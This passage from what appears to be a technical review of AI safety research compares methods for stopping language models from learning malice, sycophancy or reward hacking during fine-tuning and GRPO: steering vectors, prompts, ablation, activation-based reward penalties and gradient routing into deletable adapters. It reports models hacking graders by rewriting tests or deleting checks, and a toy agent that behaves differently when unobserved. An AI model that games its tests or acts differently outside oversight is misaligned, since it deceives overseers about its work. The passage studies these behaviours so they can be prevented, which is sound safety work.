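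The two methods also differ in how well they remove a trait the model has already learned. On the extremely malicious model, steering lowered the score by 8.9 to 88.4 points depending on its strength, while no set of prompts lowered it by more than 1.6. A model that has learned the trait already predicts malicious text well, so a prompt can't reduce the loss much further, but a vector can still create its own push during training. Single fixed prompts did somewhat better on a moderately malicious model, lowering its score of 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points.

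Prompts work best when they stay the same throughout training. Malice after training was 1.7 with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three prompts sampled at random, and 75.7 with ten. In similar tests on sycophancy, C was about the same for single prompts and sets of prompts, so the initial push can't explain why sets work less well. Grant and colleagues suspect that consistency from one step to the next matters.

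Like steering, prompting can block harmless learning. In the capital-letters test, with one fixed "evil" prompt, the model learned only 2% of the capitals it would otherwise have learned. With a fixed prompt about capital letters that never mentioned malice, it learned only 18% of the malice. Under the training recipe of Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, the figures were 39% and 79%, so how selective prompting appears depends heavily on the recipe.

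Steering was selective in one case where prompting wasn't. On responses in Spanish and in capitals, a capitals vector at strength 1 completely blocked the capitals and left the Spanish intact, while every set of capitals prompts blocked both. The capitals vector represents a simple formatting feature. The "evil" vector blocked capitals as well as malice, so it evidently affects much more than its label suggests.

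### Predicting which vectors will work

C takes only one pass over a few hundred training examples, so a researcher could use it to screen vectors before training. It correctly predicted the asymmetry between malice and sycophancy described in the previous section. On sycophantic data, the "evil" vector at strength 5 pushed strongly against sycophancy. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength left C along the "evil" direction still positive, at 0.007.

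Hallucination is the clearest failure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector at strength 9 moved C from 0.0090 to about −0.044, a larger shift than the "evil" vector produced, but the hallucination score stayed at 86.0. Prompts lowered the score to 60.7 while moving C by only 0.0033.

A push that is negative before steering doesn't always mean steering will fail. In Qwen3-4B, the push along the hallucination vector was already negative, so steering had nothing to reverse, and it failed. But for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the push also started slightly negative (−0.0013), and steering worked well. A bigger reversal doesn't always mean a better defence either. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted C about seven times as far as a prompt did, but left malice at 55.8, compared with 0.9 for the prompt.

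The check can therefore rule out some vectors, but it doesn't reliably confirm that the rest work. It also needs training data that already show the trait, which someone writing pairs before a reinforcement learning run doesn't have.

One failure occurred simply because Qwen3-4B refused to play an evil assistant, and none of its 1,000 answers counted as malicious. The difference of means from those answers separated refusals from normal replies, and steering with it did not prevent malice. Grant and colleagues then computed a new vector by running the same model on 759 pairs of answers written by Qwen2.5-14B. Adding this vector to the finished model made it malicious, and steering with it lowered malice after training from 90.4 to 42.2. This is encouraging for authored pairs because text that the model had not written, and would have refused to write, still gave a usable direction.

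### Steering away from the trait

According to the first row of the one-activation table, subtracting a trait's vector during training should make the weights learn more of the trait. This prediction is easy to test.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, which made 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Subtracting a misalignment direction during training raised the share to an average of 49.7% over three seeds, with an increase of at least 23 percentage points in each. Random vectors of the same length lowered the share to between 15.5% and 19.4%.

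This strongly supports the compensation explanation and the earlier warning that subtracting a hacking vector during training could leave a model more likely to hack.

Drake and Eberstadt also steered towards the direction while training on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with a random vector. They conclude that broad misalignment is a property of the whole weight update and can't come from pushing a model along one direction. The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Compensation would produce the same result, because a vector that supplies the trait during training removes the training pressure on the weights to learn it. Insecure code also causes very little misalignment in models of this size to begin with.

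### Removing the direction altogether

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning projects chosen directions out of the activations until training ends, rather than adding or subtracting a fixed vector. In the one-activation model, this fixes h at 0, so the loss stays at 4 whatever the weights are, the gradient is zero, and the weights don't change. A real model has other activations, so it can still fit the data in ways that don't use the blocked directions.

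Casademunt and colleagues, who developed the method, chose some directions by applying principal component analysis to the differences in activations between a model before and after fine-tuning. They chose others with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features people can often interpret. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in one Qwen model, using principal components, and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

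Ablation alters the activations that later layers receive and stops gradients from flowing back through the ablated directions. Casademunt and colleagues later tested these two effects separately. When they subtracted the projection onto those directions but let gradients through as usual, one of their two models did nearly as well as with the full method, while the other was about as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning. In that second model, blocking only the gradients gave most of the full method's benefit. They could not explain why the two models differ.

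One possible reason is that setting a projection to zero can move the activations towards the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues point out that this happens when the model's normal projection on the trait vector is negative. Ablation would then act as a form of preventative steering. The shift could be large. Grant and colleagues measured the untrained model's projection on the "evil" direction as −22.9, and setting that to zero would move the model four times as far towards malice as undefended fine-tuning did. This could explain the result for the first of the two models only if its normal projections are negative, which nobody seems to have checked.

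The second model appears to contradict the table of gradient edits, where removing the component along the "evil" vector made no difference. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, the malicious training data directly reward malicious answers, so a model that can't learn them along one direction will learn them along others. With insecure code, broad misalignment is a by-product, and the model can fit the data without it. Second, Casademunt and colleagues took their directions from the changes that fine-tuning had made, while the "evil" vector came from prompting the model before fine-tuning.

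Blocking gradients works only along the directions that training would use, and the surest way to find those is to let a model go wrong in training first. This is a serious limitation for authored pairs. Steering is less demanding because any vector that produces the behaviour may work.

Nadaf came closer to deriving directions before fine-tuning, taking them from an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on the same response preceded by a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, using 12 pairs of descriptions. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped heavily. Projecting the directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on narrow harmful data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 27.5%.

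However, the model also no longer learned the narrow task, and the share of answers that followed the harmful training data fell from 90% to zero. This might not matter to someone trying to keep a bad trait out of a model, but it shows that the subspace encodes more than a tendency to generalise badly. Removing the same subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

Nadaf then left the activations alone and removed the subspace from the gradient of the weights. Misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% with no intervention. This seems to favour activations as the explanation, but the comparison is confounded because the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix, while the weight-gradient runs trained only the two that write to the residual stream.

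The weight gradient also differs from the activation gradient that Grant and colleagues edited. Preventing a matrix from learning to write along a direction doesn't stop its existing weights from doing so. If training changes the inputs the matrix receives from earlier layers, it can produce more of the trait without its weights changing along that direction.

### Which explanations survive

Compensation remains the main explanation for preventative steering. It explains why stronger vectors overshoot, why the result doesn't depend on whether the model already had the trait, and why subtracting the vector makes matters worse. But compensation can't happen entirely along one direction, because a model can learn malice with no push along the "evil" vector, and most of steering's benefit remains without that push.

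The explaining-away account fits inoculation prompting well, but it fits steering less well, because steering works at strengths that make the data harder to predict. Blocking gradients can be enough to prevent a trait when the trait is a by-product of the data and the directions come from a model that has already learned it, but it isn't enough when the model is trained on the trait directly.

None of this automatically carries over to reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, training counteracts an overly strong vector because the data are fixed and the vector makes the model fit them worse. This effect disappears if GRPO samples its rollouts with the vector in place. On average, a model predicts its own samples better than any altered version of it would, so the loss along v is already at its minimum and the identity gives an average push of zero. That leaves the push from the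 rewards and any push from the term that keeps the model close to its reference copy. If rollouts that lie further along a hacking vector earn more, the rewards will push the weights towards hacking, and the vector itself will not counteract this.

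## Can the direction score or steer rollouts in reinforcement learning?

Penalising rollouts that score high on a behaviour direction can cut reward hacking under GRPO by about three-quarters. But in the one study that trained models this way, the models still hacked in 15% to 25% of test answers. Steering the rollouts works well for teaching a style that doesn't conflict with the reward, but no published experiment shows that it keeps a model from learning to hack.

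None of this evidence comes from just a few written pairs. The penalty used a direction from 60 pairs of short sentences, probably written by people. The steering methods used either pairs that a language model rewrote or the trained model's own rollouts.

### Steering changes what the model learns from

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so adding a vector during sampling also changes that data. GRPO runs the model once to write each rollout and again to compute the gradient. An experimenter can add the vector in either pass or both, and the choice should matter a great deal for a vector that points towards hacking.

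| Vector active while sampling | Vector active during the update | Likely effect of a hacking vector |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Few hacks to learn from, and the vector supplies part of the trait, as in fine-tuning |
| Yes | Yes | Many hacks to reward, but some of the hacking may disappear with the vector |
| Yes | No | Many hacks to reward, and the weights learn to produce them without the vector |

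These are predictions, not results. If they are right, the same vector with the same sign could prevent a habit or teach it.

No published study seems to have tested whether preventative steering can stop a model from learning an unwanted trait during reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" vector during GRPO, but they trained on maths problems, which contained no malice for the vector to counteract. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares penalties, negative rewards and inoculation prompting in Qwen3-4B, but does not include steering. Zhang and colleagues decided against preventative steering because they wanted to add behaviours rather than prevent them.

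*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on what happens when an aid is present throughout training and then removed. Le, Hua and Chawla trained two Qwen3 models with QUESTA, which adds the first half of a worked solution to each maths question, and then tested them on the training questions with and without this hint. Without it, pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right) fell by about 27% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one.

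Part of what the models could do therefore depended on the hint. The same dependence on a vector would help preventative steering, which aims for the hacking to disappear when the vector is removed. But a hint is text in the prompt, and nobody has measured how much hacking would remain after removing a vector.

### Lowering the reward of suspicious rollouts

In Advantage Modification, Wu and Tang use the direction only to adjust rewards. They built 80 sentence pairs for each of three concepts (shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness) and held out 20 of the 80. They don't say who wrote the pairs, but they state that they used language models only to polish the paper's prose, which suggests that people wrote the pairs.

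None of the pairs is about programming, but the three published "shortcut" examples all describe reward hacking in other settings. One is the support-ticket example from the first section. In another, the speaker plans to include refusal keywords whatever the content, because an evaluator checks for them. In the third, the speaker raises satisfaction scores by priming survey respondents. Whoever wrote these pairs knew fairly well what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

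The three examples also share a confound. Every shortcut text contains "I can" and the word "score" or "scores", while every partner text contains "I should". If the other pairs follow the same pattern, part of the direction may reflect the difference between what one can do and what one should do.

All three directions passed the held-back test, but only the shortcut direction was much use on rollouts. It separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. Deception scores overlapped heavily between hacks and other rollouts, and evaluation-awareness scores rose moderately as Phi-4-mini learned to hack but hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction after seeing it track hacking in models that had already learned to hack, since the held-back test alone did not distinguish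 it from the other two.

The AUROC may also overstate how useful the score is in training. It appears to pool rollouts from the whole run. Hacks are most common late in the run and honest attempts early, so any score that rose over time would help separate them. The penalty has to compare rollouts written at the same step for the same problem, and Wu and Tang don't report how well the score separates hacks from honest attempts within those groups. But the average score stayed flat when the models had no access to the tests, so it doesn't rise in every training run.

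### How the penalty works

Each rollout i gets a projection score sᵢ, which the method standardises within its group:

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean) / max(sd, 0.1)

A positive z means that the rollout looks more like a shortcut than the others in its group. Only those rollouts lose reward, in one of two ways:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − ασ(z))

Here α sets the penalty's strength, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. GRPO then computes advantages from r′ in the usual way.

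Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing all the tests earns another 3, even if the model has rewritten the tests. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains one hack, one correct solution and two failures, and only the hack has a high shortcut score. The table applies the multiplicative penalty with α = 2, as in the main experiments.

| Rollout | Reward | Score | z | Advantage before | New reward | New advantage |
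|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.5 | 4 | 1.73 | +1 | −2.45 | −1.41 |
| Correct | 3.5 | 0 | −0.58 | +1 | 3.5 | +1.42 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.01 |

Before the penalty is applied, training reinforces the hack as strongly as the correct solution. After it is applied, training discourages the hack and gives the failures almost no weight. The additive penalty is milder, lowering the hack's reward to 0.04 and its advantage to −0.80.

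### How much hacking it prevents

Wu and Tang trained each model for 200 steps. The table gives hack rates on test problems when the model could still rewrite the tests.

| Model | No defence | Suppression while sampling | Judge penalty | Additive penalty | Multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 53.4% | 23.6% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
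| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | not tested | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | not tested | not tested | 44.0% | 16.0% |

The judge penalty used Claude 4.5 Haiku to classify whether each rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator. It needed no contrast pairs or access to activations, and its results were within nine points of the multiplicative penalty's in both models.

The multiplicative penalty also restored much of the models' ability to code. With the tests locked, Phi solved 12.0% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 1.2% after undefended training. Llama solved 5.1% instead of 1.9%, and the two Qwen models solved 20.1% instead of 11.5% and 24.5% instead of 14.0%.

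This is still a failure by the standard set out in the first section, because the penalised models hacked eight to ten times as often as models trained with the loophole closed. With the loophole closed, Phi hacked in 2.5% of answers and solved 15.2% of problems, and Llama hacked in 1.9% and solved 6.8%.

The hack rate depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, α. In Phi, it was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and changed little at higher values. This is probably because, under the formula, the penalty at α = 1 can shrink a hack's reward but can't make it negative. Suppose all the hacks in a group of 16 rollouts share one score and the other rollouts share a lower one. If four or more are hacks, each hack gets more than the 0.5 that a failure earns, so training still reinforces hacking over failing. At α = 2, every hack that scores above the average gets a negative reward.

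### The cost of false alarms

The multiplicative penalty is strong enough that it can make training discourage correct solutions. For any positive z, σ(z) is more than 0.5, so at α = 2 the factor 1 − 2σ(z) is negative. A correct solution that scores even slightly above its group's average therefore gets a negative reward. At z = 0.1, the additive penalty would lower its reward from 3.5 to 3.3, while the multiplicative one lowers it to −0.17. If it is the only correct answer in a group of four and the three failures score below average, its advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73, so training discourages the only rollout that solved the problem.

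False alarms are also unavoidable, because even in a group with no hacks, some rollout scores above the average unless all the scores are equal. Yet when the models had no access to the tests, the penalty did little harm. Phi solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If scores are normally distributed and independent of correctness, half the correct solutions keep their 3.5 and the rest average about −1.2. Correct solutions then average about 1.1 overall and failures about 0.2, so training still favours correct solutions, but with much more noise.

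The noise could be more harmful when hacking is possible. In undefended runs, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. False alarms also remove correct rollouts from training, which matters most on hard problems because they have few correct rollouts.

The penalty has the opposite problem when every rollout in a group is a hack. Suppose there are four, with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3. Every advantage would be zero without the penalty, but with it the top scorer gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each, so training reinforces three hacks. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores to avoid rewarding the model for lowering its score, but normalising the penalised rewards brings that incentive back.

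### Two gaps in the evidence

Wu and Tang state that they compute the score from the last token of the prompt, which can't be right as written. All rollouts in a group share the same prompt, and a transformer processes it before the answer exists, so they would all get the same score. Every z would be zero and the penalty would do nothing, apart from any effect of rounding errors. Elsewhere they describe projecting "each rollout's hidden-state activations", so they probably used tokens from the answer, but anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which ones. The activations at the last token of an answer that ends with a fake test function may be quite different from the average over the whole answer.

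Wu and Tang also report neither the number of seeds nor error bars for the defences, though they report five seeds for the pattern in which undefended models try hacking, give it up and return to it. The multiplicative penalty lowered the hack rate by 59 to 75 points in all four models, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of seven to nine points between that penalty and the judge could easily be due to chance, given how much runs in this kind of environment vary.

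They also didn't train a model with a control direction. The low AUROCs for verbosity, formality and code style show that those directions don't detect hacks, but they don't show what happens when GRPO penalises those directions. A run with a control direction and the same α would show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the pairs.

### Suppressing the direction while the model writes

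An experimenter can block the direction while the model is generating a rollout, instead of penalising the rollout afterwards. Wu and Tang did this by removing the positive part of each activation's projection on the shortcut direction during sampling. This is the same capping operation that Meek and colleagues used on a finished model, with the threshold set to zero.

Capping eliminated hacking in their tests, but suppression under GRPO left about 70% of it. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the earlier point about how few hacks training needs.

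According to Wu and Tang, suppression does worse than their penalty because it acts only at inference time, so the weights can bypass the blocked direction. They give the same reason for the judge, but it doesn't fit there because the judge, like their penalty, changes the training reward.

Suppression could have failed in two ways. The models may have learned to hack through other activations even while the direction was blocked, much as Grant and colleagues' model learned malice without any push along the "evil" direction. Or they may have hacked rarely during training and more often once the block was gone. Comparing hack rates at the end of training with the block on and off would distinguish these cases, but Wu and Tang don't report this.

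With suppression, both models hacked less than without a defence, whereas subtracting a trait's vector in supervised fine-tuning backfired. This fits the previous section's argument about models that learn from their own steered samples.

### Teaching a behaviour through steered rollouts

Zhang and colleagues' Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO) steers the model when it samples rollouts, but not during the update. They designed it for behaviours that a model almost never shows. Rewarding such a behaviour achieves little on its own, because GRPO can only compare the rollouts it has, and few of them show the behaviour.

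The method first builds a vector, for example one for expert as opposed to elementary explanations:

1. The model answers a set of questions, with up to five attempts at each, and the researchers keep only correct answers.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites each answer in an expert style and in an elementary one. The researchers keep a pair if both versions are still correct and a judge model scores the expert one at least 70 out of 100 and the elementary one at most 30.
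3. They compute a difference of means from 200 such pairs at every layer, test which layer steers best, and keep that vector fixed from then on.

Training then repeats three steps:

1. For each question, the model writes one rollout at each of several steering strengths β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
2. Each rollout earns its task reward plus αβ, where α sets how much the behaviour counts. The bonus depends on the strength used, not on how the text turned out.
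3. GRPO computes the advantages and updates the weights as if the unsteered model had written all the rollouts.

With α = 1 and a task reward of 1 for a correct answer, the advantages look like this:

| Steering strength | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers correct | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Only the first three correct | +0.31 | +0.77 | +1.23 | −1.39 | −0.93 |

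When some answers are correct and others are wrong, training reinforces the correct ones. When all five are correct, the model would learn nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but VSPO pushes it towards the behaviour. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this push equally strong for any positive α, however small. The push is just as strong when all five answers are wrong, so the model then learns its style from wrong answers.

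The table below compares methods on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the judge's expertise score, then the accuracy. Training towards an expert style should raise the expertise score, and training towards an elementary style should lower it.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Towards expert | Towards elementary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3, 44.0% | 26.3, 44.0% |
| Fine-tuning on Claude's rewrites | 45.0, 66.3% | 21.4, 64.9% |
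| GRPO with a reward for the style | 30.6, 63.5% | 25.8, 60.1% |
| GRPO with an instruction while sampling | 30.5, 59.2% | 26.1, 52.9% |
| VSPO | 64.3, 75.4% | 12.4, 73.7% |

VSPO performed much better here. Its advantage was smaller on maths problems, where sampling with an instruction produced a style almost as elementary (20.1 against 19.9), but with lower accuracy.

A test of resistance to misleading prompts is more relevant to unwanted behaviour. Each prompt pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and the untrained model answered correctly only 23.6% of the time. Many groups therefore contained no correct rollout for GRPO to reinforce. VSPO steered some rollouts towards independent reasoning, and accuracy rose to 64.2%.

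Zhang and colleagues didn't include a random or placebo vector among their baselines. Any vector that makes the rollouts more varied might improve accuracy, so the gains don't necessarily depend on what the vector means. The changes in style are harder to explain that way, since reversing the target reversed them.

They also measured how the number of pairs affects the vector, but only by steering, not by training a model with each vector. They write that most of the improvement in the expertise score comes within the first 20 to 50 pairs, which is already more than a handful. The caption of the corresponding graph gives 100 to 150.

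The mathematical argument for VSPO is weaker than the experimental evidence. It shows that VSPO can need fewer updates than GRPO with a behaviour reward on a one-step problem with a fixed set of possible answers. The proof assumes that the distributions from positive and negative steering average out to the unsteered one, so steering can at most double the probability of any answer. Doubling does little for a behaviour the model almost never shows, which is the case VSPO is meant for.

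### Would this stop reward hacking?

In all these experiments, the target behaviour either raised the task reward or had no effect on it. Reward hacking is a different problem because the behaviour the experimenter wants to prevent raises the reward.

Suppose someone used VSPO with a hacking vector and reversed the bonus to favour steering away from hacking. Half the steered rollouts would still be steered towards hacking, so the model would find the loophole sooner. In Wu and Tang's environment, a successful hack earns 3 more than a failure, while the steering strengths differ by at most 0.6. α would therefore have to exceed 5 before a hack steered most strongly towards hacking earned less than a failure steered most strongly away from it. Even then, a hack produced under the strongest steering away from hacking would earn the full reward and the largest bonus.

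Steering every rollout away from hacking would avoid the early discovery and might delay the first hack, but any hack that did occur would still earn its full reward. VSPO therefore seems a poor defence on its own, though it might help supply honest solutions if another method identified the hacks.

### Correcting for the steering

VSPO's update treats steered rollouts as if the unsteered model had written them, which isn't true. If the vector raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, that token turns up four times as often in the steered rollouts as it should. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by

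w = min(c, unsteered probability / steered probability)

where c is a cap. The token in the example gets a weight of 0.25.

VSPO teaches a behaviour only because the vector changes which texts are used in the update, and an exact correction would remove that effect. After the correction, rollouts at every strength would represent the same unsteered mixture of texts. Because the bonus depends only on the strength, an expert text and an elementary one would earn the same bonus on average, and the model would learn neither style.

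Zeng and colleagues steer to find solutions the model would otherwise rarely sample, not to teach a style, so the correction suits their purpose. During training, they pair correct and incorrect rollouts for the same problem, group the differences in activations into three clusters, and average each cluster to get a direction. They sample eight rollouts per problem, two without steering and two with each direction. They update the directions with new rollouts as training continues.

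This raised average accuracy on six visual maths tests from 50.3% to 55.7% in a 2-billion-weight Qwen3 model that handles images and text, using the same number of rollouts as GRPO. On written maths problems, the gain was 4.9 points in a 1.7-billion-weight model and 1.9 points in an 8-billion-weight model.

The method depends on a grader that the model can't exploit. If the model could overwrite the tests, many passing rollouts would be hacks. The difference between passing and failing rollouts would then partly be a hacking direction, and steering along it would spread the hack faster. Authored pairs don't have this weakness, because their labels don't come from the grader.

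Le and colleagues go further and keep steering the model with the vector after training. At every step, they adjust the vector so that the steered model, without a hint, becomes more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with a hint. Then they update the weights with GRPO. They skip the last weight update so that the final vector still matches the model. They report an average gain in pass@8 of 2.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. They argue that the vector has to change as the model does, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed style vector still worked at later stages of training. Neither study penalised the model for moving along its vector.

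### How much a single vector can carry

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested how much a vector can do by freezing all of a model's weights and training only a vector with reinforcement learning. The vector starts at zero, and the model adds it to the residual stream at one layer. They rewarded correct answers to maths problems and trained with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO.

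Training this single vector of a few thousand numbers recovered, in most layers, a substantial part of the improvement from training the whole model. Training a vector at every layer could match full training. Much of what the model learns from reinforcement learning on these tasks is therefore equivalent to adding fixed vectors to its activations.

Much of a vector's gain can come from a trivial change in the model's output. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added that word to the end of each prompt instead, the untrained model improved by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

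The vectors also depended on the model and the layer. Vectors trained in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned version worse. The shift caused by a vector at an early layer was nearly at right angles to the vectors that training found at later layers, so a direction from one layer may not work at another.

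These results make it more plausible that a single direction could influence reward hacking, but they don't show that written pairs would yield that direction. Training optimized these vectors for reward, while written pairs reflect only what their writer had in mind. Testing this directly would take few resources. A researcher could freeze a model, train a vector in an environment with a hackable grader, and check whether the vector alone makes the model hack. If it does, its cosine similarity with a direction from written pairs would show how close the two are. Steering with each would then show whether the written direction affects the same behaviour.

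## Can the direction sort what different weights learn?

A direction from a few written pairs has so far been a poor way to decide which weights should learn from which rollouts. In the one GRPO experiment that tested this directly, the direction identified hacks only slightly better than one from pairs about vampires and werewolves, and at one measurement point it did worse. Using the direction to set an adapter's starting weights looked more promising, but reversing the direction's sign gave almost the same result.

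Both methods try to make the model learn hacking in a part that the experimenter later deletes. This can work very well with accurate labels instead of a direction.

### Learning in a removable part

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which examples. In the version introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient Routing*, the network processes every example as usual, but a mask multiplies the gradients during the backward pass. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it, and the mask can differ between examples. To remove an ability, they add new neurons, steer the updates from labelled examples of that ability towards those neurons, and delete the neurons after training.

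Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, training a small network to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but the reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the network's input showed which squares were under oversight. When they penalised the ghosts they could detect, the network learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ones otherwise. With routing, each labelled episode updated either a diamond module or a ghost module. At 5% oversight, the diamond module alone did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

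### Why a few labels can be enough

Cloud and colleagues explain this result by absorption. The labelled examples build useful features in the removable part. That part also runs on unlabelled examples, where the same features already reduce the error, so the other weights have less to learn. In one test, they confined the updates for only one word, "California", to a single coordinate of the residual stream. "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" ended up closely aligned with that coordinate too. Absorption failed in a design where only one module ran on each example, which fits the explanation.

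In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much unwanted knowledge still leaks into the weights that are kept. They trained small models from scratch on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish afterwards. Text confidently labelled as Spanish updated only the removable weights, and those weights were switched off for some of the text confidently labelled as English. Everything else trained the whole model. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. From that text, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

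Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text produced its largest relative updates in the removable weights, as absorption predicts. But Spanish is easy to tell from English, and these models learned both languages from scratch, whereas a hack and an honest solution are both Python, written by a model that already knows how to write either. The AI company Anthropic has since described a related pretraining method, GRAM, which trains small modules on particular subjects so that deleting a module removes the model's ability in that subject.

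### Routing reward hacks into an adapter

Ward and colleagues apply routing to reward hacking under GRPO with a method called GRAFT. They attach two small adapters, "retain" and "forget", to a frozen model and keep both active while the model generates rollouts. If a monitor flags a rollout as a hack, it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, the rollout updates both adapters. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

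The monitor never changes the reward, so a hack that escapes detection earns no more than one that doesn't. It does change the advantage slightly:

A = (r − mean of unflagged rewards) / sd of all rewards

Suppose a group has one hack and one correct solution, each with a reward of 1, and two failures with a reward of 0. If the monitor flags the hack, the mean of the unflagged rewards is 1/3, and the standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.5. The correct solution gets an advantage of +1.33 and the failures get −0.67 each, so the advantages that reach the retain adapter sum to zero. The hack also gets +1.33, but only the forget adapter learns from it.

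In the arithmetic environment from the first section, the monitor flagged every hack that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of hack. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing the test and instead learned to delete the check that each number is used once, which it did in about 26% of rollouts. With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts. With the forget adapter removed, the model hacked in only 1.6% of rollouts, averaged over eight seeds, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the environment with no loophole, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 60% to 79%.

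A control run updated both adapters on every rollout and deleted one at the end. The resulting model learned the puzzles as well as GRAFT did but hacked in about 22% of rollouts, so the labels matter. A model trained with no defence hacked in most rollouts, so deleting an adapter seems to remove a good deal of hacking even when the updates are unsorted, perhaps with help from the extra training described below.

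The extra training uses "anchor" problems, which have no loophole and run with only the retain adapter active. They made no significant difference in the arithmetic environment, but leaving them out reduced task performance to near zero in two of six toy environments with a 135-million-weight model.

Ward and colleagues also tested preventative steering against hacking during GRPO, so the previous section wrongly suggested that no published study had. They computed the vector from labelled rollouts, not written pairs, as the difference between mean activations on hacks and on other answers. Steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model learned the puzzles less well than with GRAFT. They then tested the trained models on coding problems from HumanEval, where the model could edit the tests. The steered model hacked in 18% of answers, compared with 29% after undefended training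 and 1.4% before training. It solved 36% of the problems, down from 61%.

### How much of this is absorption?

GRAFT's success doesn't show that absorption works in reinforcement learning, because Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. A model that already earns full reward by replacing the test gains little from discovering another hack, so undetectable hacks may never appear, as happened in the arithmetic environment. Like an inoculation prompt, the forget adapter may also make undetected hacks more likely in advance, so that each one produces a smaller update.

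Some toy environments produced undetectable hacks throughout training, and GRAFT still suppressed them. But in exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. In one environment, swapping the detectable and undetectable kinds of hack left the finished model hacking about 60% of the time, so what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't always extend to undetected ones.

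Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* were limited to small models and simple monitors. None of the monitors was a behaviour direction. To replace a monitor, a direction would have to flag hacks in the model's own rollouts while flagging few honest answers.

### What false alarms do

Precision is the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. At 40% precision, 60% of the updates sent to the quarantined adapter come from clean rollouts. If those rollouts are correct solutions, the model loses what it learned from them when the experimenter deletes the adapter.

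In the group of four above, suppose the monitor flags the correct solution and misses the hack. The advantages stay the same size, but the hack's +1.33 trains the adapter that is kept, while the correct solution trains only the forget adapter, which is removed. The forget adapter also becomes less specialised in hacking, which should weaken absorption.

Low recall seems less harmful. In the toy environments, Ward and colleagues reduced the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% to as little as 10%. GRAFT still often cut hacking substantially, and models hacked less with it than with a reward penalty at every recall level, though it often lowered task performance somewhat.

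The F0.5 score combines the two measures and gives precision more weight:

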